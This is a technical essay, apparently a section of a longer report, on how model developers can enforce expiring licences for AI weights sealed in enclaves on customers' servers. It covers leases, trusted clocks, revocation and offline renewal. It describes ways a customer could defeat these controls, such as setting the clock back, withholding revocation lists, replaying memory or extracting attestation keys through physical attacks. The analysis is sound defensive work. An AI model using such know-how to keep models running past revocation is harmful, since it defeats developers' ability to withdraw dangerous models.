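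In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that the model on the company's air-gapped Gemini appliance exists only in volatile memory and is gone as soon as the power is off. To load a new version, the appliance has to connect to Google briefly over a private line. For customers who can never connect, Cirrascale replaces the whole server. If a power cut also requires a replacement, such a customer could be without its model until the new server arrives.

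The developer could reduce this problem by letting two of the bank's machines hold the key. After one restarts, its enclave attests to the enclave on the other machine, which returns the key and the time remaining. The restarted enclave should count that time from when it sent the request, as in a lease renewal, so that the bank can't gain extra time by delaying the reply. A power cut that stops both machines would still end the service.

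If a sealed key has no counter or trusted clock, the bank can restart the model whenever it wants. But it can also restore old records and set the clock to any date, so the expiry depends on the bank's honesty.

Adding a monotonic counter stops the bank from erasing recorded use, but the counter doesn't include time when the machine is off. If the bank ran the model continuously for the first 30 of its 90 days, it would have 1,440 hours left. It could make those hours last nearly four years by switching the machine on for one hour a day.

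Only the fourth configuration enforces a calendar date through restarts. Intel's withdrawn service offered both the monotonic counter and the battery-powered clock. On current servers, the developer would have to supply a separate clock that signs its readings. The enclave could request the time from it at each start, reject a slow reply, and then track elapsed time with the processor's own counter. A simple end date would then need no protection against rollback, because every old copy of the signed licence has the same date. The enclave would still need the monotonic counter to enforce quotas and the minimum software version.

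### How long should a lease be?

Suppose the enclave holds a lease of length L and renews it every R. If the connection fails, the model keeps running for between L − R and L. It has the full L if the failure comes just after a renewal, and only L − R if it comes just before the next one is due. As before, a revocation can take up to L to take effect.

| Lease (L) | Renewed every (R) | Outage the model always survives | Longest outage it can survive | Slowest revocation |
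|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 61 days | 1 day | 60 days | 61 days | 61 days |

If a bank's access is revoked on day 30, it loses the model by day 37 under a 7-day lease. With a 90-day lease, the revocation may have no effect before day 90, when the licence would have ended anyway.

The policies in the last two rows both guarantee 60 days of service during an outage, but daily renewals let the developer revoke 29 days sooner. To guarantee service through an outage of length D, the developer needs a lease of D + R, where R is the time between renewals. Frequent renewals put almost no burden on a connected customer, so R should be small, and the developer mainly has to decide how long an outage the customer must be able to survive.

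The developer could also have the enclave stop as soon as it receives a signed refusal. A bank that stayed connected and let messages through would then lose the model within R, but one that blocked the refusal would keep the model until its lease expired.

Google sets a very short limit on time offline for the connected version of Gemini, which runs in confidential virtual machines on the customer's own certified hardware. According to Google Cloud, the deployment and Google exchange a regular attestation signal, called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

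Other software on the same platform can run offline for much longer. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* describes clusters that have their management software on site and can keep workloads running offline for up to seven days, compared with 30 minutes for Gemini. During a two-day network failure, a customer's other applications could keep working while its model was switched off.

How well the 30-minute limit would hold against a hostile owner depends on what enforces it. If software outside the virtual machine handles the shutdown, an owner who took control of that software could leave the model running. A timer inside the virtual machine would be much harder to defeat, provided it used a protected clock.

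Google also treats restarting offline separately from running offline. A machine that reboots while disconnected can't rejoin its cluster by default, because it can't refresh its authentication key. Customers can allow offline reboots for a set period of up to seven days. A model developer could also offer separate settings for running and restarting offline, and a customer with reliable power might accept a short restart window in return for a longer lease.

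### Accidents, deliberate disconnection and air gaps

In an accidental outage, both sides want the model to keep running. The developer can choose L so that L − R is longer than any outage the customer is likely to have. Google Cloud likewise helps customers of its software-only product prepare for an unplanned loss of connection, but tells them not to routinely run it disconnected.

The enclave can't distinguish a deliberate disconnection from an accidental one, but the developer has more evidence. When its broker stops receiving renewal requests, the developer can call the bank to ask why. An honest bank can usually find another way to renew, perhaps over a mobile phone, since the messages are small files. If the bank goes silent the day after the developer warns it about an unpaid bill, an accident is less likely. The developer still can't reach the enclave, but it can withhold updates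 and support, or go to court, while it waits for the lease to expire.

A sealed model at a permanently air-gapped site never renews its licence over a network, so R is the time between deliveries of new licences by hand. Google's air-gapped racks, for example, are built to run disconnected long-term and need no connection to Google or the internet (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*). Google supplies the hardware for this version, whereas connected customers can use their own (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

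### Licences carried in by hand

An offline recipient can also renew its licence using a memory stick. An employee carries the enclave's random number and attestation evidence to a connected computer, sends them to the developer, and brings back the signed licence. As in an online renewal, the new licence period starts when the enclave makes the request. If the round trip takes three days, a 30-day licence has 27 days left when it arrives.

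If the bank's enclave keeps the random number only in memory, a power cut before the licence arrives makes that licence useless. The developer can send licences for fixed dates, such as 1 to 30 April, without a request if the enclave has a clock that keeps running through power loss.

Petrie proposes an even simpler procedure for air-gapped AI chips under Offline Licensing, a scheme that disables any chip lacking a regulator's licence. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator then decides how many licences to issue at once. Issuing more at once reduces paperwork but leaves the regulator less able to halt the chips in an emergency. The developer faces the same tradeoff when it sets L.

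Sending a revocation list would not reliably let the developer revoke an air-gapped model sooner, because the bank can choose not to deliver it to the enclave. The list would be a signed, numbered file naming the licences and enclave versions the developer has withdrawn. The enclave can't detect that a newer list exists, so it continues with the old one. The developer could have the enclave require a list less than 30 days old, but that would work the same way as a 30-day lease.

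The bank can keep running the model if it withholds a new revocation list from the enclave, but not if it withholds a new licence, because an enclave with a trusted clock stops on the expiry date unless a new licence arrives. The developer should therefore put the number and hash of the latest list in each new licence. If the enclave refuses to install a licence without the matching list, a bank that wants another 30 days has to deliver both. This is useful when the developer wants to renew the licence but retire an enclave version with a security flaw.

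Air-gapped customers already bring in software this way. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells them to download it on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive, and verify its checksum, a short value computed from the file. The checksum reveals a damaged or altered copy but doesn't ensure that anyone delivers the update.

### Microsoft's offline AI containers

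Microsoft has a simpler licensing scheme for some of its closed AI models, including those for speech recognition, translation and document analysis. It packages them as containers, bundles of software that run on the customer's own computers. The customer downloads a licence file by starting the container once while online. According to Microsoft, this file also serves as a key that decrypts certain files in the container. Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* says the licence file has an expiry date, after which it can no longer be used to run the container.

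navba-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee who answered a customer in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, gives the term as three months for a trial, after which the customer needs an annual licence. If Microsoft wanted to withdraw a model from a disconnected customer early in the year, it might therefore have to wait most of a year. It has one other source of leverage. A new version of a container may not start with the old licence file, so a customer who wants updates has to come back for a new one.

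A container doesn't isolate its contents from the machine's administrator, and it normally takes the date from the host. Unless Microsoft has added some protection, an administrator could keep an expired licence working by setting the clock back. Microsoft gives access only to strategic customers and partners who need to work offline, and charges for the whole commitment period in advance. These restrictions may be enough for a document scanner, but they would be a poor defence for a model that someone had a strong reason to keep.

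### Offline video licences

Film and television services have long sold expiring licences that work offline, and they face the same choice about where to keep the key. Microsoft's *License Persistence* describes the two options in PlayReady, its copy-protection system for video. A non-persistent licence stays in volatile memory and ends with the session, while a persistent licence is stored on the device so that the viewer can watch a downloaded film offline. Fora Soft, a video software company, gives typical rental terms as 30 days to start a film and 48 hours to finish it.

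PlayReady checks expiry against a trusted clock rather than the device's ordinary clock. According to Microsoft's *License and Policies*, a player that receives a licence with an end date must have set its trusted clock and must refuse to decrypt the film once the date has passed. Players don't have to include a trusted clock, but those without one can't use time-limited licences. Microsoft also runs a time service from which players can set their trusted clocks.

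Microsoft accepts either a hardware "secure clock" or an "anti-rollback clock". Preventing a clock from going backwards is a weaker guarantee than keeping correct time. A clock that stopped whenever the device was off would never go backwards, but a licence timed by it would last longer than intended.

Microsoft strongly recommends giving each licence a begin date as well as an end date, to hinder anyone who sets the clock back. For a model licensed from 1 April to 30 June, the enclave would not run if the clock showed March. But if the bank could adjust the clock, it could still set it back to 1 April every time it reached 30 June.

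Contracts between studios and services can also require a player to fail closed. One of Law Insider's *Secure Clock Sample Clauses* requires the system to detect tampering with the clock and disable all time-limited content. For viewers who stay online, Axinom, which sells video licensing services, rechecks their permission at each renewal and can refuse to renew.

Commercial video products show that offline expiry can work, but a sealed model is a harder case. The maker of a video player can build in a hardware clock, whereas the bank's server probably has no clock that the enclave can trust. The stakes are also higher, because a bank that defeats the clock keeps a working model, while a viewer gets only a few more evenings with one film.

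### Should the model stop when permission runs out?

If the enclave kept serving after its lease ended, any customer could get a permanent licence by disconnecting. This matters most for safety. A developer might learn after delivery that its model gives effective help with serious crimes. The customers most likely to misuse the model are also the most likely to disconnect, so the developer couldn't withdraw it from them.

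Losing access to a model can harm customers who have done nothing wrong. A day's loss is a nuisance for a hospital that uses a sealed model to draft letters, but if the hospital relies on the model to sort urgent scans overnight, patients may wait longer for treatment. Public bodies are already among the customers for on-premises models. SC Media lists three Singaporean government technology agencies among the early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud.

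The developer can reduce this harm without failing open. It can give a hospital a longer lease than a bank, and the enclave can warn staff as soon as a renewal fails. With a 30-day lease and daily renewals, staff would have at least 29 days to restore the connection or arrange a substitute. But the longer lease would also give anyone who took over the hospital's machine more time to use the model.

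If the developer goes out of business, its broker stops responding and every customer's lease runs out. In Mithril Security's prototype, shutting down the custodian's server has this effect by design. A customer might therefore ask for an independent party to take over renewals. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, the Weight Custody Manifest already allows for a custodian separate from the model's builder. Alternatively, the developer could sign a licence with no end date and deposit it with an escrow agent, who would release it only if the developer failed. Anyone who stole that licence could undo the expiry, so it should name the one customer machine on which it is valid.

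Customers abroad also have to consider the supplier's government. Google markets its on-premises products to organisations with strict data sovereignty rules. Keeping the machine in the country satisfies rules about where data may go, but it doesn't prevent the supplier from switching the model off. If a government ordered Google to stop the heartbeat for a foreign customer, the connected version of Gemini would shut down after about half an hour. A 90-day lease renewed monthly would give the same customer at least 60 days to find a replacement.

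The inability to revoke a model offline protects the customer in this case. If the bank has a sealed key and 60 days left on its lease, it can disconnect, and neither the developer nor a government can then stop the model remotely until the lease expires. A government that wants to enforce export controls would see those 60 days as a gap.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

The best-known public argument against remote shutdown is about chips, not models. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejected proposals for built-in controls that could disable its GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer.

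NVIDIA was under pressure in both China and the US. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that a US lawmaker had proposed mandatory location checks and start-up restrictions on AI chips to prevent smuggling into China.

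NVIDIA's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It points out that its GPUs are used in hospitals' medical scanners and in air-traffic radar. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. NVIDIA accepts remote-wipe features on phones because they are optional software under the user's control. It compares a chip kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

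Petrie's paper, published the year before, addresses some of these objections. To reduce the danger of a stolen signing key, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group. A thief with one key then couldn't forge a licence, and under the two-thirds rule, the chips would keep working if a few regulators were unavailable. Offline Licensing also needs no hidden remote command. The owner knows the terms, and the chip stops only when its allowance runs out.

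Petrie and NVIDIA also disagree about sales. Petrie argues that licensing might let manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export rules now exclude, whereas NVIDIA expects it to damage trust in American technology. The Chinese summons partly supports NVIDIA's view, since suspicion of such features alone caused trouble. But Petrie notes that NVIDIA built restrictions on cryptocurrency mining into its products in 2021, so the company has not always objected to limiting what customers do with their chips.

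Much of NVIDIA's argument doesn't apply to a sealed model. When a lease ends, one program stops and the GPUs remain available for other work. The bank agreed to the terms and rented the model for 90 days, unlike the driver in the comparison, who bought the car. But the bank can't turn the lease off, so it isn't the kind of optional, user-controlled software that NVIDIA approves of.

The objection about hackers still applies, because the key broker is a single point of failure for all its customers. An attacker who disabled the broker would stop all renewals. With 7-day leases renewed daily, the developer would have at least six days to repair it before any running model stopped. If the enclaves also stopped models immediately on receiving a signed refusal, an attacker who stole the signing key could stop every connected model at once. A developer that serves hospitals might reasonably leave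 that feature out and accept slower revocation.

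## How much of this holds when the recipient owns the hardware?

Leases, expiry dates and quotas are checks in the enclave's program, so they hold only while the hardware protects that program. The attacks discussed so far use the operating system, disk, network and clock, but the bank also owns the server and can open the case. If it can read the enclave's memory, it can take the weights and ignore the checks. If it can restore old contents to that memory, it may be able to undo a quota. If it can forge an attestation, the developer's key broker will send the weights key to a program that has no checks.

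### What memory encryption no longer detects

Most of an enclave's data sits encrypted in separate memory chips because the processor has little room for it. Encryption hides a value but doesn't show whether it is the latest one, which is also why the bank can restore an old sealed record.

Early SGX processors for PCs could detect when someone replaced a block of protected memory with an older copy. According to Gueron (2016), data that the processor reads from protected memory must be the data it last wrote there. To ensure this, the processor kept a tree of counters. Each write raised a counter, counters higher in the tree protected those below, and the top level stayed inside the processor. If someone put an old block back, it no longer matched its counter.

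Checking the tree took extra memory reads, which slowed programs down. *SecScale* (2024) says this limited enclaves to between 128 and 256 megabytes, while Awad and Karp (2022) put the limit at 96 or 192 megabytes in *Enclave-Accelerated Replay*. These limits are all far below the hundreds of gigabytes that a large language model needs.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel removed the tree from SGX on servers instead of extending it. Storing more top-level counters inside the processor would have increased protected memory only in proportion. Each level added to the tree would have multiplied protected memory by eight. Server SGX now supports up to 512 gigabytes of protected memory, according to *SecScale*. Reaching that from 128 megabytes would have taken four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096), each reducing speed.

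Other defences still stop software from replaying memory. A spare bit beside each line of memory records whether an enclave wrote it, and if an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the system disables SGX. Firmware also checks at start-up that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. The bank's administrator therefore can't restore old memory using software alone.

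These defences don't protect against someone with physical access to the memory. The next table combines Johnson and colleagues' comparison with a technical paper from Intel (2026) on SGX and TDX on current servers. Intel offers a basic mode, called logical integrity, and a cryptographic mode that adds a short authentication code to each line of memory.

| Protection against a physical attacker | Early client SGX | Server SGX in 2021 | Current servers, basic mode | Current servers, cryptographic mode |
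|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Yes | Yes, with limits | Partly | Partly |
| Detects altered data | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Detects replayed data | Yes | No | No | No |

Memory encryption protects secrecy against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, but less well against one who can watch it change.

### Why a lease survives old memory better than a quota

Even if the bank could restore old contents to a running enclave's memory, it wouldn't gain any time on a lease that the enclave measures with the processor's protected timestamp counter. The counter is inside the processor and keeps rising, and an older copy of the lease has an earlier end date. The enclave still has to detect altered memory, because corruption could change the end date to a later one.

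A quota is more exposed. If the enclave reserves queries in blocks of 1,000, it keeps the number left in the current block in memory. By restoring that number to 1,000, the bank would get another thousand queries without raising the monotonic counter. Checking the counter before every query might not help, because memory also holds the random number used to prove that the counter's reply is fresh.

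Replaying memory selectively would be hard in practice. Recently used values are often in the processor's cache, where changes to the memory chips don't affect them. Intel also derives the memory key partly from a value that changes at each reboot, so memory contents saved before a restart are useless afterwards. A bank with the skill to do this would probably take the weights instead.

### Attacks that the vendors exclude

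In 2025, two teams showed that physical access is enough to break attestation on current servers. Their attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. Intel acknowledged that both could expose attestation keys, which sign an enclave's evidence. It said such attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it didn't plan to list them as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. It also said the cryptographic mode can give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

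The WireTap team then extended its work to newer memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that the attack is out of scope.

AMD takes the same position. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a separate report from researchers. However, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a flaw in its security firmware that requires physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

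NVIDIA's position on physical attacks is less clear. The company says that its GPUs never expose their signing key to software, firmware or the host system, but its account of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs doesn't discuss physical attacks. A sealed model running on GPUs also depends on the CPU's attestation evidence, and SecurityWeek reports that attestation keys extracted from CPUs can help an attacker compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing.

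These exclusions make sense for a cloud service, where the customer relies on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the machines. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well a platform is physically protected. In the licensing case, the developer needs protection from the bank, which is also responsible for physically protecting the hardware.

This may rule out delivering very dangerous models to an untrusted site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two levels require TEEs with protection against physical attacks, and neither Intel nor AMD promises full protection against such attacks.

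A bank that wants to avoid a licence fee is unlikely to hire a hardware laboratory to attack the device and risk a lawsuit, but a buyer working for a hostile government might consider the same attack cheap.

### How vendors restore trust in a platform

A vendor can repair many flaws by updating firmware, and attestation lets the developer check that the bank has installed the update. Each component that an enclave's security depends on has a security version number, which appears in the attestation evidence. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a verifier can check these numbers along with the signature and the software measurements. Intel publishes signed data that rates each combination of versions as up to date, out of date or revoked. Since version 4 of Intel's certificate service, this data can also list the known flaws.

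Intel calls the whole process TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the set of components that must be secure. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains how the bank installs the fix. Some SGX updates require it to shut down every enclave, raise the version number and start the enclaves again. Others need new firmware from the server's manufacturer and a reset. The bank can sometimes update TDX's own software while virtual machines keep running.

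The developer's broker may keep accepting unpatched machines after Intel discloses a set of flaws, because Intel's service by default supplies the new verification data only 12 months later. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so a broker with default settings won't get the stricter data until 10 February 2027. The broker can request the data early, and a developer who distrusts the recipient probably should have it do so. However, the broker could then refuse a key to an honest bank that is still waiting for its server manufacturer to release an update.

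Firmware updates can't add replay protection that the memory hardware lacks, and they can't make an extracted attestation key secret again. The remedy for a stolen key is revoking the platform's certificate. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates, and its registration service rejects revoked processors.

The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel announced that it had updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to download lists issued after 9 November. It also warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older list and would keep accepting the fakes.

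Intel could respond because the researchers had reported their work and made the bot public. A bank that extracted a key would have no reason to tell anyone, so every check would pass until Intel learned of the theft.

### Proof of who has the machine

The 2025 attacks have prompted proposals to make attestation cover the hardware's owner or location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often confuse evidence about software with evidence about who has custody of the hardware. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol that combines evidence from the chip manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator.

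Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft still in progress, sets out its format. The signer may be the machine's owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, but not Intel, so the developer has to decide whose signatures to accept.

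The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. It relies on expiry dates and recommends short validity periods, but Intel's own tool defaults to five years. If a machine changes owners, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives it a new identity that old endorsements don't match.

A truthful endorsement of the bank's server would name the bank, which the developer already knows. Endorsements would help if the developer released weights only to machines run by a data centre company it trusts. The bank could then rent such a machine, but it would no longer have the model on its own premises.

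### What revocation does to an enclave that already has the key

Suppose the bank's server gets the weights key on day 0, and on day 30 Intel revokes the server's certificate:

1. Intel publishes a new revocation list that includes the certificate.
2. The developer's broker downloads the list.
3. The bank's server restarts, attests again and requests the weights key.
4. The broker finds the certificate on the list and refuses.

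Until step 3, the revocation has no effect on the bank. The processor doesn't check Intel's list before it runs an enclave, and the running enclave already has its key. The same is true when the developer starts to require a newer security version. The bank can put off the update and its restart for as long as it likes.

| The bank's position on day 30 | Effect of revoking the certificate |
|---|---|
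| It hasn't yet received a key | The broker refuses to release one |
| The enclave renews a 24-hour lease with fresh attestation | The model stops within about 24 hours of the last renewal |
| The enclave keeps the key in memory and has no lease | The model runs until the next restart |
| The enclave has a sealed key and no lease | The model can even restart, until its licence expires |
| The bank has extracted the weights | None |

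A security update wouldn't disable the sealed key either, because an SGX enclave can still open files that it sealed before the update.

The lease in the second row works only if the enclave still runs its program as written. Intel may have revoked the certificate because someone has broken into the platform, in which case the bank may no longer need the enclave to run the model. Leases combined with revocation are therefore most useful when a machine has a known flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

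### Checking a revocation list also needs a clock

A revocation list is a signed file, so the bank can present an old one. Verification data from Intel therefore includes a date by which the verifier should get a newer version. The source code of *dcap-qvl 0.3.0*, a library for checking Intel attestations, compares that date with the current time and rejects the data if the date has passed. But the calling program supplies the current time, so the check is only as reliable as that program's clock.

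The bank can't change the clock of a broker on the developer's premises, but it may control the clock when its own machines verify each other, for example when two disconnected servers share the weights key so that one can restart. Suppose the revocation list is valid from day 20 to day 50, and Intel revokes one of the servers on day 30. If the verifying enclave gets its time from the host, the bank can keep resetting the date to day 40 so that the old list always looks current.

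The verifying enclave therefore needs trusted time to decide whether it can trust another platform. Its clock depends on its own platform, which Intel may have revoked. Each new licence could require Intel's latest revocation list, just as it can require the developer's, but the enclave would still have to rely on an old list until the next licence arrived.

Intel's verification library also lets verifiers accept expired data, which allows longer grace periods. This may be reasonable for a hospital with an unreliable connection, but it gives a dishonest customer more time to use a revoked machine.

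### What wiping a key achieves

When permission ends, the enclave can overwrite the key that decrypts the weights. The key is only a few dozen bytes long, so this takes almost no time, and the bank can't read the encrypted file on its disk without the key. But this works only if the bank can't access another copy of the key, such as a sealed copy in an old backup or one in a second enclave.

If the enclave wiped only the key, the model could keep running from the weights already decrypted in GPU memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement in which the processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across, and the GPU decrypts them into its own memory. The unencrypted weights have therefore been in both the TEE and GPU memory, and the serving program may have made further copies while loading them.

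In another arrangement, only the GPU can use the key and the processor just passes on encrypted data, so there are fewer copies of the weights to find. In both arrangements, the enclave should stop the model, overwrite the weights in GPU memory and any copies in processor memory, wipe the key, and shut down.

Even a careful wipe depends on hardware in the bank's building. The enclave can overwrite a secret with zeros, but without replay protection the processor can't later confirm that the memory still contains zeros. A reboot makes any old contents of processor memory unreadable because the memory key changes. The bank decides when to reboot, though a virtual machine can at least shut itself down.

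The developer might ask for a signed report that the enclave has wiped everything, as a supplement to a wipe rule like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest. Attestation can show that an approved program produced the report. If the program is correct and the platform is sound, this is good evidence that the program ran its wiping routine. It doesn't prove that no usable copy exists anywhere, because the measurements cover only the software in one enclave and can't rule out a copy that someone took from memory before the wipe. A bank with an extracted attestation key could also forge the report.

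The developer can make these reports more useful by logging every key release, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for detecting misuse. If the broker has released the key to four enclaves, the developer should expect four reports and would know which enclave to investigate if one were missing. Four valid reports would not rule out an extracted copy.

### After one successful extraction

To enforce a 90-day licence, the hardware has to protect the weights whenever the model is running, because the bank needs to extract them only once. If it extracts the unencrypted weights on day 5, it has a copy it can run without the enclave's clock, counter or licence check.

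Shortening the lease gives the developer little protection against this kind of theft. The weights are in memory from the first minutes of service, so a one-day lease still exposes them, though for less time than a 90-day lease. The developer may not learn of the theft, because the original enclave can keep renewing its lease and reporting the correct measurements.

The risk also grows with the number of customers. Suppose the developer delivers the same model to 100 customers, and each has an independent 1% chance of extracting the weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Giving each customer a different key doesn't reduce this risk, because every key decrypts the same weights and one extracted copy can supply everyone.

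The developer can still withhold later versions of the model and sue a customer it can identify. If it revokes the bank's licence on day 30, the sealed model will stop when its lease runs out, but the copy from day 5 will keep working.
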